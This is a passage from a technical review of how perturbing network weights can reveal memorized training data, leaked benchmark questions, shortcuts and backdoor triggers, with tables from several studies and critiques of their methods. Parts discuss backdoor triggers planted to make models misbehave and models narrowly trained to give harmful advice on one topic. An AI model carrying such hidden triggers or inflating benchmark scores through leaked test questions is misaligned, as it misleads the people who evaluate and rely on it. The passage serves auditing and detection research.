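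In their stronger tests, they trained 256 networks on random halves of each dataset. They attacked one network by comparing its confidence on an example with that of reference models, drawn from the other networks, that did and did not train on it. The last two columns show the share of training examples the attack identified while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 unseen examples.

| Data | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, SAM | Identified, ordinary | Identified, SAM |
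|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 76.5% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 (hospital records) | 46.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

The networks trained with SAM were more accurate on new data, but their training examples were easier to identify. The differences were modest, and a few results from other attacks went slightly the other way, but the overall pattern held across datasets and attacks. Kim and colleagues report similar behavior for other training methods that seek flat minima.

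Their explanation is that SAM learns more from atypical examples. They estimated leave-one-out scores for CIFAR-100 networks trained with SAM and compared them with Feldman and Zhang's published scores for ordinary training. With SAM, fewer images had scores near zero and more had scores in the middle of the range. SAM memorized some tiger images more than ordinary training did, including close-ups of heads and pictures of tigers in water. These images are unusual but correctly labeled, so learning them can help the network classify similar new images.

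To test this, Kim and colleagues sorted the test images into five groups by how much the network's answer depended on a handful of training images. SAM's advantage came mainly from the group whose answers depended on the fewest training images. On the most typical images, ordinary training did very slightly better. This fits Feldman's long-tail argument for why memorizing rare examples can help.

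Feldman's work also limits this explanation. The average leave-one-out score equals the generalization gap in expectation, so if SAM narrows the gap, any increase in mid-range scores must come with a decrease in others. Kim and colleagues compared their own scores with published ones, so other differences between the two sets of networks could also account for part of the shift.

A second mechanism requires no extra memorization. Networks trained in the ordinary way were extremely confident about examples outside the training set more often than networks trained with SAM, which made those examples look like training data. Suppose an attacker guesses that an example was in the training set whenever the network's confidence exceeds 0.92, and that 95% of training examples pass this threshold. If 40% of unseen examples also pass, the attacker is right about 95% of the first group and 60% of the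 second, an average of 77.5%. If SAM lowers the 40% to 35%, the average rises to 80%, even though the same 95% of training examples pass.

Kim and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models that fit their training data exactly. In these models, the outputs on training examples are fixed, and a small penalty on sharpness reduces how much the outputs vary on unseen examples. They showed that this lower variation makes both simple confidence attacks and more sophisticated attacks work better. Deep networks do not satisfy the assumptions exactly, but the measured differences in confidence are consistent with this result.

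These results are a reason not to treat a network's flatness as a sign that it has not memorized particular examples. Flatness may still be linked to a small generalization gap, since the networks trained with SAM did better on new data. The results also do not show that measured flatness itself caused the extra exposure, because Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM does not always produce a flatter network. But an auditor who took training for flatness as evidence of privacy would have preferred the CIFAR-100 networks trained with SAM, where the attack identified 31% of the training images, compared with 27% without SAM.

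## Finding recited text and leaked test questions by disturbing the weights

An auditor might disturb a language model's weights to find passages that it can recite, or test questions that leaked into its training data. Merullo and colleagues removed recited text with a curvature-based edit, but they needed known memorized passages to set it up. Rounding, pruning and adding noise don't require such passages. However, these methods can reveal memorized text only if they affect it more than similar text that the model never saw.

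### Recitation after rounding

In *Bits and Memories*, Sasi (2026) measured how much recitation survives quantization in three Pythia models. Public lists record which 64-token training passages each Pythia model can recite. Sasi gave each model the first half of a passage from its list and counted a success only if the model produced all 32 tokens of the second half. To tell forgetting from general damage, Sasi also measured perplexity on a sample of text from the source of Pythia's training data. The table shows the effect of rounding each weight to four bits. "Capability kept" is the original perplexity divided by the perplexity after rounding.

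| Model size (weights) | Recitation kept | Capability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 39% | 71% |
| 410 million | 27% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 72% | 96% |

When rounded to eight bits, every model kept at least 97% on both measures. At four bits, every model lost more recitation than capability. Sasi found the same pattern with a second four-bit format and, on the two larger models, with a separately written rounding method. Sasi suggests that recited text depends on finely tuned weights, while general capability is spread more redundantly across the weights.

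Sasi also concludes that quantization does not protect training data. The largest model still recited most of what it had recited before, which supports this conclusion. The claim that more recitation survives in larger models is weaker, because it rests on three sizes and the middle one kept the least. Recitation survived best in the models that quantization damaged least overall, so its survival may depend on how much quantization damages a model rather than on the model's size.

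### Why exact matches look fragile

As with the curvature-based edit, small errors on each token add up in an exact match, while perplexity reflects the average loss per token. Suppose rounding gives each token an independent 1% chance of going wrong. The share of passages that survive is then

$$0.99^{32} \approx 0.72,$$

which is the result for the largest model. In the same way, an error rate of about 4% per token would explain the result for the 410-million-weight model, and about 3% would explain the result for the smallest.

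Sasi summarizes the comparison with a selectivity score,

$$s = \frac{\log m}{\log c},$$

where $m$ is the share of recitation kept and $c$ is the share of capability kept. A score above 1 is supposed to mean that memorized text decays faster than capability. But if each token survives with probability $p$, then $m = p^n$ for an ending of $n$ tokens, and the score becomes $n \log p / \log c$. It grows in proportion to the length of the ending. The largest model scored about 8 with 32-token endings. With four-token endings it would score about 1, and with 64-token endings about 16, although the weights would be the same in every case.

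This does not show that recited text is robust. A 1% error rate per token and a 4% rise in perplexity are not comparable either. A fairer test would have the original model continue passages it has not memorized, then count how often the rounded model produces the same 32 tokens. Models' predictions are usually less certain on such passages, so rounding might change those continuations more often than the recited ones.

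The errors also seem less evenly spread than the calculation assumes. After four-bit rounding, the 410-million-weight model recited 22.8% of the listed passages in full. If every token had the same chance of going wrong, the model would get about 16 tokens right on average before its first mistake or the end of the passage, but Sasi measured roughly 12. Either some passages must therefore go wrong early while others are recited in full, or the first few tokens must be the hardest to get right. Differences between passages could help an auditor if they reflected how strongly the model had memorized each one, but Sasi did not test this.

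### Pruning and noise

In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) pruned Pythia models of five sizes and tested whether the models could still continue training passages exactly. The table shows results for the three largest models after removing the smallest weights across the whole network, averaged over two pruning levels.

| Model size (weights) | Weights removed | Passages recited, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
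|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 20% and 30% | 1.5%, 0.5% | 9.3, 10.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 30% and 40% | 1.8%, 0.9% | 8.2, 9.0 |
| 12 billion | 35% and 45% | 2.2%, 1.4% | 7.4, 8.2 |

Pruning cut recitation by a third to two thirds and raised perplexity by 8 to 11%. Pruning only the attention layers of the largest model cut recitation further, to 0.8%, but raised perplexity by 45%. These results also rely on exact matches, so they have the same problem as the rounding results.

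The results for the smaller models are also hard to trust. In the detailed figures, the unpruned 410-million-weight model recites about 1.5% of passages in the comparison with light pruning but 0.5% in the comparison with heavier pruning. The model is the same in both cases, and with 5,000 passages the difference is too large to be chance.

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, report something closer to a full sensitivity curve. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights on medical questions mixed with patient records, some of which they repeated ten times. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They then added noise to the adapter and measured near-verbatim recitation of the repeated records and accuracy on medical exam questions.

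| Noise size $\sigma$ | Near-verbatim recitation | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 28.8% | 55.1% |
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| 0.03 | 1.1% | 51.1% |
| 0.04 | 0.1% | 38.4% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 11.0% |

Between noise levels of 0.01 and 0.03, recitation almost disappeared while accuracy fell by only 4 points. This is not strong evidence that memorized text breaks first, because the two tasks depended on different weights. The model could learn the patient records only through the adapter, but it could answer many exam questions using its original weights, which had no noise added. Reciting a record also requires a nearly correct sequence of about 50 tokens, while a multiple-choice question requires only one correct choice.

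Bossy and colleagues also compared the noisy model with earlier checkpoints from the same training run. Adding noise gave no better balance between recitation and accuracy than stopping training sooner, so the noise may have weakened everything the fine-tuning added, not just the memorized records.

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) added noise to the activations after the first layer and measured how similar the activity in later layers was to that of the undisturbed model. In all six model families, the later layers removed part of the noise, but less of it for recited passages than for others. This is better evidence that recited text is sensitive, because the measure does not depend on reproducing 32 tokens exactly.

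However, the difference may partly reflect the kind of text. About three quarters of the passages that the Pythia models recited were code or other highly structured text, and noise may spread differently through code than through prose, whether or not the model has memorized it. The experiment also disturbed activations rather than weights, so its results do not directly predict the effect of weight noise.

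### Weight noise as a test for training passages

In *MoPe*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used weight noise for membership inference and compared it with simpler tests. They reasoned that a trained model's loss should curve more sharply with respect to the weights on a training passage than on an unseen one. For each passage, they added noise to several copies of the model and measured the average rise in loss. For small noise, this rise is proportional to the trace of the Hessian of the loss on that passage. They took a larger rise as evidence that the passage was in the training data.

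The experiment used 1,000 training passages and 1,000 held-out ones from the same collection. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training passage scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. The rewording test replaces some words in the passage and measures how much lower a probability the model assigns to the new version.

| Model size (weights) | Low loss | Rewording | Weight noise |
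|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 50.7% | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| 160 million | 51.2% | 51.5% | 64.6% |
| 410 million | 51.3% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| 1 billion | 51.6% | 53.2% | 56.7% |
| 2.8 billion | 50.4% | 51.0% | 56.5% |
| 6.9 billion | 52.3% | 50.6% | 52.2% |
| 12 billion | 52.5% | 50.4% | 51.6% |

This is direct evidence for weight perturbation, but only for the smaller models. With 1,000 passages of each kind, chance alone can move an AUC by about 2.5 points, so the three tests are practically tied at the two largest sizes. Li and colleagues suspect that the noise estimate becomes less accurate as models grow. They averaged over 20 noisy copies of the smaller models but only ten of the two largest, because each copy takes a lot of computation.

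Even the best result is too weak to show that a particular passage was in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen passages, weight noise on the 410-million-weight model identifies 7.2% of the training passages. The loss test identifies 2.8%, which is worse than the 5% expected from guessing. Li and colleagues also chose the noise level that gave the highest AUC for each of the smaller models, an advantage the loss test did not have.

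Combining the two tests helped slightly on the largest models, raising the AUC at 12 billion weights to 54.4%. This suggests that the tests detect partly different passages, although Li and colleagues chose the weighting of the two that gave the best result.

Li and colleagues also tested images, training a tiny network on MNIST until it reached 94% accuracy on training images and 84% on test images. Here the ranking was reversed, with an AUC of 78.3% for the loss test and 63.5% for weight noise. On this network they could also compute the exact trace of the Hessian for each image. Its correlation with the noise score was 0.42, so the noise score reflects curvature, but not very accurately.

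Weight noise strong enough to destroy the network's predictions could turn this test into a worse version of the loss test. Every example would end up with a similarly high loss, so the loss would rise most for the examples that started with the lowest loss. The rise would then contain the same information as the original loss, plus some randomness. This may have happened on MNIST, but it cannot explain the results for the small language models, where the original loss revealed almost nothing. Those results are some evidence that Arpit's finding, that weight noise moves outputs equally far on seen and unseen inputs, does not extend to language models.

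### What access to the weights adds in theory

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, derived a membership inference score that depends on the gradient and the Hessian as well as the loss. According to an influential earlier argument, auditors do not need the weights because the loss on an example contains everything relevant to whether the network trained on it. That argument relies on a simplified description of training, in which the probability of ending up with particular weights depends only on their training loss. Suri, Zhang and Evans showed that this description does not fit ordinary training, which takes steps of a finite size on random batches.

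If training uses no weight decay, their inverse-Hessian score is

$$\frac{\ell}{1+\mu} - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{n}\|H^{-1}g\|^2 + 2\,(H^{-1}g_0)^\top(H^{-1}g)\right).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $g$ is its gradient, and $g_0$ is the combined gradient from all the other training examples, divided by the number of examples $n$. The learning rate is $\eta$, and $\mu$ is the momentum, which sets how much of each training step carries over to the next. Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ turns a gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move in response to it.

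The term with $g_0$ matters most. Suppose the network has one weight, each example is a number $z$, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$. The training set contains 1 and 3, and the auditor wants to know whether it also contains 8.

- If it was, training settles at the average of all three numbers, $w = 4$. The slopes for 1 and 3 are 3 and 1, which add up to 4, and the slope for 8 is −4. The slopes cancel only if 8 is included.
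- If it was not, training settles at $w = 2$. The slopes for 1 and 3 are 1 and −1, which cancel by themselves.

The same happens in the full formula if training ends exactly at a minimum. If the example was in the training data, $g_0 = -g/n$, so the part in brackets equals $-\|H^{-1}g\|^2/n$. If it was not, $g_0 = 0$, so that part equals $+\|H^{-1}g\|^2/n$. The score therefore moves in opposite directions in the two cases.

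Unlike adding noise, the test leaves the weights unchanged. It gives the most influence to flat directions, because $H^{-1}$ is largest there, whereas weight noise gives the most to sharp ones.

Suri and colleagues compared the score with three other tests on very small networks. The first used only the loss. The second, self-influence, used the example's gradient and the Hessian but not the gradients of the other examples. The third, LiRA, needed no access to the weights. It compared the model's loss on the example with the losses of reference models, some of which had trained on that example and some of which had not. The table gives each test's AUC.

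| Data | Loss | Self-influence | LiRA | Inverse-Hessian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 53.1% | 53.1% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| MNIST, odd or even digits | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 50.7% | 50.7% | 57.8% | 59.4% |

The inverse-Hessian score did best on shopping records, where it identified 7.5% of the training examples, compared with 1.0% for LiRA, while wrongly flagging one unseen example in 1,000. On images, the two tests were close. Self-influence also uses curvature but was no better than the loss, so using curvature alone is not enough.

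However, computing $g_0$ requires all the other training records. To check whether having these records explained the score's advantage, Suri and colleagues also gave them to a test that uses only the loss. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the loss-only test had an AUC of 73.7%, compared with 79.1% for the inverse-Hessian score. Access to the weights therefore seems to help beyond what the other records provide. But the score performed much worse when they relaxed the assumption that the auditor has the other records, and an auditor who has nearly all the training data can usually search it for leaked questions.

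The derivation also assumes that leaving out the example would not change the Hessian or the final loss. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold unless the example is an outlier. According to Feldman, networks are most likely to memorize outliers, so the theory is least reliable for the examples most likely to be memorized. Computation also limits the method, because the exact version has to store and invert the full Hessian, and the approximate version took 85 seconds per example even on a network with 32 hidden units.

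### Rounding as a contamination detector

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *RN-F*, proposed a test designed specifically for contamination. Residual-Noise Fingerprinting runs an example through the original model and through a four-bit copy, then compares the activations in each layer:

$$r_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{d_\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{d_\ell}\big|h_{\ell,i}(x) - \hat h_{\ell,i}(x)\big|.$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of unit $i$ in layer $\ell$ of the original model, $\hat h_{\ell,i}$ is the same unit's activation in the four-bit copy, and $d_\ell$ is the number of units in the layer. The test measures how large these differences normally are on 512 clean examples, then flags any example whose differences are unusually large.

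Le and colleagues report AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on three models, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 for the best of three competing tests. These are much higher than the figures for membership inference, but the task was different. The models had between 1.2 million and 13 million weights, and only one was a language model. All three processed product catalog data.

The experiment also counted different kinds of examples as contamination. Some were training items that Le and colleagues had repeated 100 times. Others contained backdoor triggers, which are patterns, such as a special token or an engine size of 999, planted to make a model misbehave. The reported scores combine these cases, and a test could detect an engine size of 999 just because the number is strange, so the AUC for memorized items alone could be much lower.

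The explanation for the method also has a gap. Le and colleagues argue that rounding errors cancel on clean examples but not on contaminated ones. However, $r_\ell$ averages *absolute* differences, which cannot cancel. If the errors are spread evenly between $-q$ and $q$, their average absolute size is $q/2$ whether or not the positive and negative errors balance. The guarantee of low error rates does not explain why contaminated examples would have larger differences, because it assumes that they do.

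A simpler explanation is that unusual inputs produce larger activations. Rounding a layer's weights changes its output in proportion to the size of its input, so the test would detect unusual inputs rather than memorized ones. Comparing examples with equally large activations would help separate the two explanations.

None of the competing tests used the probability that the model assigns to an example, the obvious baseline for detecting memorized items. The results show that rounding can reveal something unusual about an input, but not that it detects leaked test questions better than simpler methods do.

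### Replacing the units that carry leaked answers

The tests described so far are meant to identify individual examples. Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, instead tried to recover the score a model would have had without contamination. Their method finds the units involved in giving leaked answers and replaces their activations with those of the base model that the tested model was fine-tuned from. They call these units shortcut neurons, where "shortcut" covers both leaked answers and familiarity with a benchmark's format.

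To find the units, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the base model. One copy trained on questions from the benchmark's test set and the other did not. They then used two scores:

1. For each unit, they compared its activation in the two copies at the last token of each benchmark question. The score is the square root of the average squared difference. A unit that behaves very differently in the contaminated copy is a suspect.
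2. For groups of 512 neighboring units, they replaced the activations with the base model's and measured the effect on accuracy. A group scores well if the replacement lowers the contaminated copy's accuracy but leaves the clean copy's accuracy unchanged.

With accuracies written as fractions, the second score is

$$C = (a_{\text{con}} - a'_{\text{con}}) + 1 - (a_{\text{clean}} - a'_{\text{clean}}),$$

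where $a$ is accuracy before the replacement and $a'$ is accuracy after it. If the contaminated copy falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the clean copy from 0.20 to 0.19, the score is 1.19. If both fall by 0.10, it is 1.

Zhu and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-ranking units, about 1.4% of those in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. To evaluate a model, they ran the base model on the same text, copied its activations for these units into the model under test, and generated the next token with that model. They added the token to the text and repeated these steps until the answer was complete. This resembles unit ablation, except that the replacement values depend on the text instead of being fixed at zero.

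The table gives results for versions of LLaMA2-7B on half of the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column shows accuracy on a different set of mathematics problems that Zhu and colleagues used as an uncontaminated reference.

| Fine-tuning data | Original score | Score after replacement | Score on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 |
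| Test questions, once | 40.5 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0 | 30.2 | 23.7 |
| Reworded test questions, once | 33.4 | 20.5 | 23.3 |
| Unrelated instructions | 20.2 | 21.5 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K's official training set | 35.0 | 28.5 | 24.6 |

The method removed most of the inflated score. The model that trained five times on the test questions fell from 80.0 to 30.2, while the one that trained on unrelated instructions rose by only 1.3. Targeted replacement is far more informative here than random damage, because deleting random units could lower both scores without showing an auditor which one had been inflated.

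The 6.5-point drop for the model trained on the official training set is harder to interpret, because using that set is legitimate. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to familiarity with the format of the questions. The last column partly supports this explanation. Training on the official set raised the GSM8K score by 16.5 points over the base model but raised accuracy on other problems by only 7.9. After the replacement, the GSM8K gain was 10.0 points, closer to the gain on other problems.

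A fall of this size is still weak evidence of cheating. Replacement lowered Mistral-7B's score by 7.1 points after the model had trained once on reworded test questions, hardly more than the fall for legitimate training in LLaMA2-7B. Replacement can also change scores that have nothing to do with the leaked questions. On a separate mathematics benchmark, it raised the score of the model trained on the official training set from 39.9 to 45.2.

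The method needs known contaminated examples because a unit's role is not visible from its weights. Zhu and colleagues could identify the units only by creating a contaminated copy of the model and comparing it with a clean one. The units they found with GSM8K also worked for another mathematics benchmark, where a contaminated model's score fell from 83.2 to 38.5, so an auditor may not need to repeat the search for every benchmark. But the units differed a lot between model architectures, so each architecture needs its own search.

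The method copies replacement activations from the base model and assumes that this model never trained on the test questions. If it did, copying its activations could restore the leaked answers instead of removing them. The method therefore suits an auditor who suspects that someone fine-tuned a public model on a benchmark. It does not help when a developer trained a model from scratch on contaminated data and has no clean earlier version.

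### Tests that leave the weights alone

Most contamination tests examine only a model's outputs. The simplest ones use likelihood, on the assumption that a model assigns higher probability to a question it has trained on. One version uses the perplexity of the whole question. Another, Min-k%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, such as the bottom fifth, because even unusual words should get a higher probability if the model has trained on the passage.

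A different test checks whether a model's outputs are peaked. The model generates one answer by always choosing the most likely token, then 50 more with some randomness. If many of the random answers are nearly identical to the first, the model may have memorized the answer. This test needs only generated text, so it works on models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) compared these tests on small Pythia models fine-tuned on data that included benchmark questions. The table shows how accurately two of the tests separated leaked GSM8K questions from clean ones in the 410-million-weight model. Half of the questions were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

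| Weights that training changed | Copies of each question | Peaked outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Small adapter | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| Large adapter | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Large adapter | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All weights | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All weights | 10 | 96% | 100% |

The peaked-output test exceeded 55% accuracy in only seven of 27 combinations of training method, number of copies and benchmark, while perplexity did so in 26 and Min-k% in 25. The peaked-output test failed when the model had learned from the questions without memorizing the answers word for word. A perturbation test for fragile recitation would probably miss the same cases.

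The accuracies for perplexity are a best case, because Sela chose each cut-off using questions already known to be leaked or not. Every model had also just finished fine-tuning on the leaked questions, which makes detection easier. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the loss test barely beat guessing on passages from a model's much larger original training set.

Further training can weaken the output tests too. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested models trained first on benchmark questions and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. After 64 steps of reinforcement learning, the peaked-output test had an average AUC of 57% and a test based on rewording the question had 50%, while a test that used a reference model had 88%.

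Another approach is to put other text, such as examples of similar questions, in front of a passage and measure how much the passage's probability changes. This disturbs the input rather than the weights. Le and colleagues describe one such method, ReCaLL, as strong at membership inference, but it needs the model's token probabilities.

The best head-to-head evidence for weight noise is that it beat raw loss on small language models, but this advantage disappeared at 6.9 billion weights and was reversed on images. The inverse-Hessian score sometimes beat a strong test based on reference models, but it needed the rest of the training data. There is no direct comparison of weight noise and likelihood on leaked benchmark questions, since Sela did not disturb the weights and Li and colleagues did not test benchmark questions. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate perplexity in one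 pass through the model. Weight noise takes 10 or 20 extra passes, so it would have to be clearly more accurate to be worth using.

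## Shortcuts, hidden triggers and narrowly trained behaviour

A network that has memorized nothing can still fail on new data if the rule it learned is a shortcut. The rule may rely on a simple cue that works on most of the data, such as a background that predicts which animal is in a photograph. It may rely on a hidden trigger, or backdoor, which changes the network's answer only when a rare pattern is present. Or it may produce a behavior on only one topic, such as harmful advice on medical questions. In this section, memorization means fitting training examples that the network's rule gets wrong. It is measured as the difference between training and test accuracy within a group of similar examples.

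### What description length predicts

Suppose a training set has 5,000 photographs of land birds and water birds, and the background matches the type of bird in 95% of them. A network can learn to recognize the birds, or it can go by the background and memorize the 250 exceptions. Recording which photographs are exceptions takes about

$$5{,}000 \times \left(-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95\right) \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

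If the rule for recognizing birds takes over 1,430 bits more than the rule for recognizing backgrounds, the shortcut has the shorter description even with its exceptions. The shortcut's description can also be shorter when both rules are equally long. For example, if the birds are so hard to see that the intended rule gets 10% of the photographs wrong, its exceptions take about 2,350 bits, compared with about 1,430 for the shortcut's.

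*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) analyzes a linear classifier whose inputs are a noisy version of the intended feature, a background feature, and extra noise features that let it fit individual examples. The more weight the classifier puts on the background feature, the more errors it makes on the rare examples whose background points to the wrong class.

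If rules with shorter descriptions are more robust to weight perturbations, the background rule should be robust and the memorized exceptions should be fragile. A sensitivity curve averaged over all the photographs would mostly reflect the background rule, so a network that relies on this shortcut could appear more robust than one that recognizes birds. If the network gets the exceptions wrong even in training, there are no fragile memorized answers to detect.

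A trigger is different because the network learns it in addition to the ordinary rule. For a black-and-white patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image, the pattern takes 25 bits to describe, its position about 10, and the class it leads to about 3. The backdoored network's description is therefore only about 38 bits longer than a clean network's. By this argument, the backdoored network should be at most slightly more fragile, and there is no reason to expect the trigger itself to break early, because one short rule covers every image that carries the patch.

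The prediction is clearer for behavior limited to one topic, which should be harder to learn than the same behavior without that limit and easier to disturb by perturbing the weights. "Give harmful advice if the question is medical" contains everything in "give harmful advice", plus a condition. If all the training examples are medical, learning the condition doesn't improve the model's fit to them.

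### Simple cues and flat minima

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether networks prefer simple cues when several work equally well. The training images were drawings of simple shapes in which color, shape, size and orientation always changed together, so each was enough to predict the label. These features varied independently in the test images, so a network's predictions showed which one it was using. All three architectures preferred color, and two used almost nothing else.

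Scimeca and colleagues estimated the complexity of each cue by looking for the smallest residual network that could fit its labels with under 1% training error. The network needed about 1,200 weights for color, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape. Even 273,000 weights were not enough for orientation.

They then trained separate networks to use each cue and plotted how the loss changed as they moved the weights in two random directions. The networks that used color had wide, flat minima, while those that used orientation had narrow, steep ones. They also disturbed the weights and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that used color returned to it even after large disturbances, but networks that used another feature increasingly switched to color. This result also favors the simplest cue, although the retraining test measures which solution training reaches rather than how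 robust a trained network is.

On photographs of faces, networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age, and the loss minimum for ethnicity was slightly flatter than the one for age. If the intended task were to judge age, a flatness test could rate a network that sorted people by ethnicity above one that sorted them by age.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which changing one pixel in each training image makes the class easy to predict. An 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 images altered this way had a much flatter loss surface than one trained on the originals. A network that had already learned from the original images also ended up in this flatter minimum after further training on the altered ones. Both studies judged flatness from plots of the loss surface, which is weaker evidence than a score corrected for reparameterization. But the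 direction agrees with Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that sharpness reflects how intricate the boundary between classes has to be, since a single pixel allows a very simple boundary.

Training for flatness doesn't necessarily make networks depend more on shortcuts. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, compared SAM with ordinary training on datasets where two features predicted the label. They then fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal features, using balanced data in which the two features were unrelated. The table gives that classifier's error in percent. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and Waterbirds contains land and water birds on land and water backgrounds.

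| Data and feature | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, hair color | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| CelebA, gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| Waterbirds, background | 21.8 | 19.7 |

SAM improved the network's information about both features, although the improvement for backgrounds was about as large as the variation between runs. Surprisingly, the background was the harder feature in Waterbirds, perhaps because earlier training on ImageNet had made birds easy for these networks to recognize. A cue that looks simple to a person may therefore not be the simple one for a given network.

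Springer and colleagues attribute the improvement to SAM's uphill step rather than to flatness. The step temporarily reduces the influence of features that the network already uses well. Examples that the harder feature fits badly then count for more, and training takes larger steps toward learning that feature. In an artificial task, these two effects together accounted for the whole benefit. The results show what information is available inside the network, but not whether the network's own answers depend less on the shortcut.

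### Which groups lose accuracy first

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background in Waterbirds. The table shows the results for a 50-layer residual network.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird on land (common) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.4 |
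| Land bird on water (rare) | 47.8% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
| Waterbird on land (rare) | 69.6% | 57.0% | 12.7 |
| Waterbird on water (common) | 97.6% | 96.3% | 1.4 |

The gap is much larger for the rare combinations, so that is where the network memorized. But memorization explains only a small part of the poor test accuracy on those combinations. The network misclassified more than half of the land birds on water even in training, as one would expect if it relied on the background.

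*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows how memorization can let a network keep relying on a shortcut. In an artificial task, networks first learned a misleading cue that fit most of the data, then began to fit the exceptions. If the examples had individual details to memorize, the network memorized the exceptions and kept the shortcut. Without such details, it had to learn the intended feature to fit the exceptions, and it generalized well.

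You and colleagues looked for the memorized examples by setting one to three channels (the units of a convolutional network) to zero. For each group, they chose the channels whose weights most affected that group's loss. Training accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points for the rare groups but by no more than 2.2 for the common ones. The pattern was similar when they chose the channels with the largest weights, which are the same for every group. Adding noise to the chosen channels' weights also affected the rare groups more, but the changes were much smaller.

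The contrast between groups doesn't prove that these channels store memorized examples. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly whenever its score is positive, and a disturbance adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that score. An image with a score of 2 would be misclassified about 2% of the time, and one with a score of 0.5 about 31% of the time. Rare combinations probably include many images with low scores, which would be misclassified most often whether or not the network had memorized them.

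Better evidence comes from the test images. When You and colleagues disturbed the channels, training accuracy on the rare groups fell in nearly all cases, but test accuracy on the same groups was fairly stable. If the channels helped recognize difficult birds in general, both should have fallen.

### Why harm to rare cases does not prove a shortcut

Pruning has similar effects on networks that classify photographs of faces. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that when networks trained to predict blond hair in CelebA were pruned, underrepresented attributes were especially common among the most affected images. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), as summarized in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026), later used the same photographs and found that extreme pruning made networks less certain of their answers, and that this uncertainty was directly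 linked to increased bias.

A network without any shortcut could show the same pattern. If it recognizes birds by their shape but has seen only three photographs of a rare heron, it may identify that heron correctly, yet a small weight perturbation may be enough to remove that ability. Feldman's long-tail argument implies that good networks contain a lot of such fragile knowledge.

To separate the two explanations, an auditor can compare rare birds on their usual backgrounds with common birds on unusual ones. If pruning lowers accuracy on both groups, rarity is the simpler explanation. If it lowers accuracy only on the birds with unusual backgrounds, a shortcut is more likely. The auditor can also test for a shortcut more directly, without perturbing the weights, by replacing the background and checking whether the answer changes.

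The choice of test images also matters. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) alternated pruning with retraining to produce small networks that were as accurate as the originals on ordinary test images. These networks could be much worse on noisy images or images with altered weather, contrast or brightness. A sensitivity curve measured only on ordinary images would have missed this loss, although the experiment involved retraining and so differs from simply damaging a finished network.

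Rath and Maliakkal tested three language models for stereotypes, using questions that cannot be answered from their text. Each question offers a stereotypical option, another option and "unknown", which is always correct. Random guessing picks the stereotype a third of the time. Their most careful pruning method removes the weights with the smallest product of weight size and typical input. The table shows its effects.

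| Model | Rise in perplexity, half the weights removed | Stereotypical answers, unpruned | Half removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 46.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 27.6% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

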